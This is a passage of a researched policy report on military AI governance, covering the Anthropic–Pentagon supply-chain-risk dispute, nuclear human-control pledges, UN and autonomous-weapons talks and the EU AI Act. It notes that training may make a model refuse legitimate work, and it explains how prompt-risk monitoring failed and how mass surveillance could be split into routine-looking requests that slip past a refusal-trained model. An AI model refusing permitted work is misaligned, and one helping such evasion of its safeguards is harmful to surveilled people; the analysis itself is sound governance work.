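Judge Karen Henderson dissented, evidently because she thought Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary of her dissent in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* seems to be missing a "not".

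### After the rulings

The Pentagon did not wait for the appeals court. In early September, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described plans to finish moving to other companies' models within weeks. That timeline, roughly seven months from Trump's order, suggests that even a determined customer can't replace a widely used model quickly.

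The label may also have effects beyond its legal scope. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor might stop just to avoid having to prove that Claude played no part in its military work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate which threats it had in mind. In *The D.C.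 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. In mid-November the case was still open.

### What the other companies accepted

Hours after the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The deal reportedly included a technical "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was describing a competitor on the day his own company lost its government business, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work.

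The eight companies that agreed in May to supply classified networks presumably accepted the "any lawful use" wording that the Pentagon now requires, although they may have added their own technical safeguards. This wording forbids illegal surveillance and illegal attacks but allows lawful uses that the supplier considers dangerous or unreliable, which were the uses in dispute.

When one company insists on a limit, the main effect is that the customer goes to another company. If eight companies can supply a suitable model, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all eight refuse is only 43 per cent (0.9⁸). The real chance is probably lower, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the remaining companies, and they have now seen what refusing can cost. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026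 revenue by several billion dollars.

Anthropic's refusal forced the government to defend its position in public and in court, which a quiet deal would not have done. But none of this created a rule that binds the Pentagon when it uses another company's model.

### One model for the office and the battlefield

The same general-purpose language model can draft a letter, translate a document or summarise intelligence about a target. Even a single instruction, such as matching a list of names to their latest known locations, might help to evacuate embassy staff, find suspects or prepare a strike. Governments can restrict missiles themselves because they have few civilian uses, but any limit on a general-purpose model has to apply to its use, which is harder to observe than the product.

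| Limit | How it worked for the military version of Claude | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | It banned particular uses | Anthropic could neither see nor block a breach |
| Training | Anthropic tries to make Claude follow human values and intentions | The model may refuse legitimate work or fail to recognise a harmful purpose |
| Monitoring | Software gave each prompt a risk score | Anthropic could not read the scores, and the software could not intervene |
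| Testing | The Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new model | The customer decides which behaviour counts as a fault |

Strengthening one of these limits can make another dispute worse. If Anthropic could read the Pentagon's prompts, it might detect forbidden surveillance, but it would also learn military secrets. If it could switch Claude off, it could enforce the contract, but that would justify the Pentagon's fear of losing the model during an operation. An independent inspector with access to the records could avoid some of these problems if the Pentagon could not dismiss the inspector at will.

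Surveillance is especially hard to recognise from individual requests. An agency that wanted profiles of ten million Americans could send the model ten million requests, each to summarise one person's records. Each request might look like a routine background check, so a model trained to refuse mass surveillance would have little reason to refuse any of them. Only someone who could see the requests together would notice the scale.

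The ban on autonomous warfare has a different gap. If a human approved the Minab strike, using Claude to prepare it would probably have been within Anthropic's terms, even if that person checked very little. A contract could also require a recent image of every fixed target and a second reviewer using separate evidence. But Anthropic could not have enforced those terms either, because it could not see whether the military followed them.

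## Which rules apply and what they leave out

A company's contract terms can't bind a government that can buy elsewhere, so lasting limits have to come from treaties, laws and public commitments. As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with military AI. Governments have instead made statements, passed UN resolutions and written national rules. Most of the nuclear commitments concern the decision to launch.

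### The treaties that lapsed

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and forbidden each to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is still in force, but its review conference, normally held every five years, ended in May without an agreed document. The chair had already cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

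Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the end of New START largely on Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. It doubts that arms control designed for two superpowers can work for three. Any agreement on AI would therefore have to come from governments that agree on very little about nuclear weapons.

### The Biden–Xi statement

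In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment is one sentence in both governments' accounts of their meeting. Neither leader signed anything, and the sentence has no definitions, inspections or penalties. Pranay Vaddi, then responsible for arms control at the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call it an agreement, only a sign that the two countries have the same intention.

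The sentence does not mention warning, intelligence analysis or target planning. Chris McGuire, a former official who helped shape the American position, thinks a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be a serious mistake, because AI could greatly improve early warning. McGuire recalls that when he proposed a pledge in mid-2021, defence officials were puzzled that anyone would want a machine to make the decision. The pledge was easy to make because it ruled out something they did not want to do.

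### What seven governments have said

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some statement in favour of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. SIPRI's earlier count was just over half, before India and Russia made their statements.

| State | Main statement | What humans are to control |
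|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Statement with the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
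| Russia | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons |
| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations | Decisions on nuclear use; Pakistan "supports" the principle |

None of these statements is legally binding, and their commitments differ. Suppose a satellite detects a launch, software combines its data with radar readings, an analyst writes an assessment, a program lists possible responses and the president picks one. The Chinese commitment covers only the last step, while the American, British and French wording also covers the steps that inform the president. In most of the scenarios about warning and advice, the failure occurs in those earlier steps.

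But nobody has explained what human control of those earlier steps would involve. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" describes a weapon that needs an operator to select and authorise each target, which fits a missile but not a program that summarises intelligence. The promise could require a person to check the satellite data before the software combined them, or only to look at the finished report. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found no shared definition of "human control" or "human in the loop", and little clarity about each country's position.

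Russia's position is the hardest to interpret. In December 2024 it called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. The objection is partly fair, but it also leaves Russia free to decide what "a decisive role" means. An underground officer who can launch after losing contact with Moscow might count as playing one.

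### The UN resolution on nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, the first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" human control and oversight of NC3 systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI will not on its own start a decision to use nuclear weapons, and to explain how they will put this into practice. They may withhold information where national security requires it. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding.

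The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports the reasons some of them gave. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to NC3. The text mentions benefits only for verifying and carrying out disarmament. Pakistan wanted it to also cover nuclear risks from AI outside NC3.

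Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. As of July 2026, however, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle, which makes Russia's position less persuasive.

Three governments therefore voted against a demand that closely resembled their own pledge. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid creating expectations that others could hold them to. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda, which gives countries without nuclear weapons a regular opportunity to ask about it.

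### Summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The 2024 summit in South Korea produced a voluntary "Blueprint for Action", which repeats the American, British and French wording on nuclear weapons almost exactly. Those three countries and Pakistan endorsed it. The United States also issued a voluntary Political Declaration on military AI in 2023 and invited other states to join.

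The third summit moved from September 2025 to February 2026 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a broad resolution on military AI, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. The resolution's only decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

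The United Nations handles military and civilian AI separately. Its new 40-member scientific panel on AI, which is supposed to give governments an independent picture of the risks, is allowed to study only non-military uses. The panel can therefore study a general-purpose language model used in a hospital but not the same model used by an army, although the model is equally prone to making things up in both settings.

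### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty with 128 parties. Once switched on, these weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The parties agree that international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. A growing number favour banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with that law and restricting all others.

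Much of the disagreement in the talks on autonomous weapons is about which weapons to cover. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to keep guided missiles out. Most states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and feared that listing identification as a separate condition would exclude too many weapons. In 2025, many states supported requiring "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but the United States denied that existing law already requires this.

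The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At the review conference in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. A proposed binding "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were gone by half past three. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

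The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward, according to a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC's assessment fits the text better, because the parties did not settle whether the instrument will be binding, and either Russia or the United States can still veto it.

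The majority of states could take the matter to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus and where 163 states have supported a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). They could also write a treaty outside the United Nations, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could discourage sales and make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the armies in most of the scenarios unless their governments joined.

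Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would miss many of the nuclear dangers, because a weapon is not autonomous if software proposes a target and an officer approves it, however little the officer checks. The General Assembly's separate resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025, does not cover such cases either. The United States voted against it after supporting the previous year's version.

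### American law

Congress has gone further than the president's pledge in one respect. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 says that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Vaddi describes a case where this could matter, in which a president approves an option to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and attack the mobile launchers. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi sentence because the president made the decision, but Congress's wording might also require commanders further down to approve each step. The United States has no nuclear delivery systems with this kind of autonomy today.

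The section states a policy, and its "should" is weaker than "must". It also covers only the execution of decisions, leaving out the advice behind them. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* reported that there was no known American guidance for judging which uses of AI in NC3 were acceptable, and no way to compare them with non-AI alternatives. Yet in March 2026 the head of American nuclear forces described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission, as quoted in Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander was talking about analysing large streams of data, which need not involve warning or launch decisions.

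The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons leave open whom a machine should obey in a domestic constitutional crisis. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it, and the Insurrection Act allows such use in several broadly worded situations. The threat of prosecution is a weak deterrent to a president who controls the prosecutors. Congress also wrote both laws for human soldiers, who can refuse an order and later testify about it.

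### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and companies that break it face large fines. It restricts several forms of population surveillance. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company uses it. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, so lawmakers had limited room to cover these uses. If a military system is later used for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use.

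Whether the AI Act applies depends largely on what a government calls national security. The same cameras might be used for ordinary policing one week and by an intelligence service the next, and only the policing would clearly fall under the Act. Other law, including the European Convention on Human Rights, still limits secret surveillance. But the national security exclusion means the Act's own safeguards do not cover the agencies that a repressive government would be most likely to use.

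### Where each scenario falls

| Scenario | Closest rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds hidden missiles and submarines | New START, until February 2026 | It limited weapons, never the software used to find them |
| AI distorts nuclear warning or advice | American, British and French pledge on "informing" decisions | Which steps need a person, and what that person must check |
| A language model recommends a nuclear threat | The same pledge | Threats, since the pledge concerns the use of nuclear weapons |
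| AI in a conventional war endangers nuclear forces | UN resolution on military AI | Any ban on attacking warning satellites or command posts |
| Automatic nuclear retaliation | Human-control statements of seven states | Israel, North Korea and any way of checking |
| An attack on a rival's AI project | UN Charter's ban on the use of force | Much covert sabotage, and who judges whether a project is dangerous |
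| A great power supplies AI targeting in a proxy war | UN talks on autonomous weapons | Target lists on which a human acts |
| An officer approves a mistaken AI target | International humanitarian law | How recent the evidence must be and how long a review should take |
| A small group seizes power with military AI | American rules on autonomous weapons and domestic use of troops | Whom the machines obey if a president and a court disagree |
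| A surveillance state becomes permanent | EU AI Act | National-security uses, and governments outside the EU |

Three of the gaps are in areas that diplomats already discuss. To close them, diplomats could define human control more precisely, persuade the remaining two nuclear states to make a statement, and extend the talks on autonomous weapons to software that proposes targets. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* points out that the nuclear risks of autonomous weapons and decision-support systems have had noticeably less attention than AI in nuclear command. Yet a mistake by either kind of system could affect a nuclear decision even if every state kept its pledge of human control.

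An international agreement would do little to fill the gaps in the rules on coups and permanent surveillance, because the government that signed it would also be the danger. Protection against them has to come mainly from courts, legislatures and armed forces that the ruler doesn't control.

### Reviewing nuclear systems for AI

A state can adopt one remedy, the fail-safe review, without a rival's agreement. This is a comprehensive, independent and repeated check of how a nuclear system could fail and cause an accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out such reviews with AI specifically in mind. Past reviews could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, but neither assumption is safe for AI. The reviews would also bring together the people who build advanced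 AI and the people who operate nuclear forces, two groups that know little about each other's field.

A state benefits from finding its own faults even if its rival does nothing, and it can keep the findings secret. But secret findings do little to reassure the rival, and a government can ignore a report that nobody else has read.

Reviews could also fall behind updates. If a program receives four major updates a year and is reviewed every five years, it will go through 20 versions between reviews. Important updates would need their own smaller reviews. Reviewers would also have to follow data that reaches leaders from outside NC3.

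The Federation of American Scientists' workshop suggested that reviewers compare each proposed use of AI with simpler ways to get the same benefit. For example, if the purpose is to give leaders more time, a government could change its plans so that leaders don't have to decide before the warheads land. This might gain more time than faster software, without adding a new program that could fail.

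### Keeping AI away from the enemy's nuclear command

Governments could also agree not to use AI to target each other's nuclear command. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. He proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

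A simple firebreak might be a list of early-warning radars, satellites and command posts that targeting software may not propose without approval from a very senior official. A state could adopt such a list on its own, and has good reason to, since it doesn't want a junior officer to start a nuclear crisis by accident. The list would address the case where software recommends disabling a communications satellite that turns out to carry nuclear warnings.

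A shared list would be harder, although India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear facilities every year since 1992 under an agreement not to attack them. That agreement mainly concerns sites such as reactors and enrichment plants. A list of command posts would be far more sensitive, because the enemy could use it to choose targets if the agreement failed. A state might also list purely conventional satellites to protect them from attack. The more equipment conventional and nuclear forces share, the more military advantage a state gives up by not attacking it.

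### Would an agreement be out of date before it took effect?

Perry World House argued in November 2026 that people overstate the problem of AI changing quickly while treaties take years, because what matters is how fast armed forces can absorb AI. They have to change training, doctrine and routines before a new tool makes much difference, so an agreement reached now would deal with capabilities that will still be developing for years. AI's commercial origin might even help, because companies already publish some of their testing methods, and governments could refer to those in an agreement without revealing a classified programme.

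The argument is strong for NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop found that much of the American system was too old to use AI in operations immediately, which leaves time to set conditions while engineers modernise it. The argument is weaker for conventional war, because American forces already relied on targeting software in the Iran war and the Pentagon is trying to adopt new models faster. Diplomats therefore have much more time to set conditions for NC3 than for the conventional systems in which SIPRI's chain of events begins.

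Slow adoption does not solve the problem of cheating. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, stresses that restrictions on AI are hard to verify and recommends that states manage the risks by imposing limits on themselves. Software is easy to copy, hide and change, and no nuclear power would let a rival examine the programs in its command system.

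How much verification matters depends on what a state would gain by cheating. McGuire argues that taking the president out of the first decision to use nuclear weapons would add a lot of risk for very little benefit. A government that believes this will keep a promise not to do it, whatever its rival does and even without inspections. By contrast, Vaddi says the United States would not want to give up submarine tracking, because in a nuclear war it would try to destroy the enemy's forces. A ban on tracking would need very good verification and probably won't happen.

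The promise not to automate is weakest for Russia, which seems the state most likely to break it. McGuire thinks an automated system might suit Russia, whose leaders worry more about whether anyone would carry out their orders after a first strike. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that states would believe their rivals had connected automated launch to early warning, whether or not they had. An unverified pledge does little to change that belief.

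Confidence-building measures could help a little, though they wouldn't prove anything about software. Governments could agree on terms, describe which decisions need human approval, warn each other before large exercises and promise to report dangerous accidents over a hotline. The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with measures like these before attempting more ambitious agreements. They would be useful partly because officials find it harder to maintain a false description of a command system when they have to answer questions about it every year.

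States could also agree to measures that rivals can observe. Kimball recommends moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. More countries could store their warheads apart from their missiles, as China and India typically do in peacetime. Inspectors could check storage sites much more easily than software. Putting the warheads back on the missiles would take time, whatever the software did, and might be visible from space. But a government that feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack would be reluctant to agree, and better AI tracking of those missiles would give it more reason to refuse.
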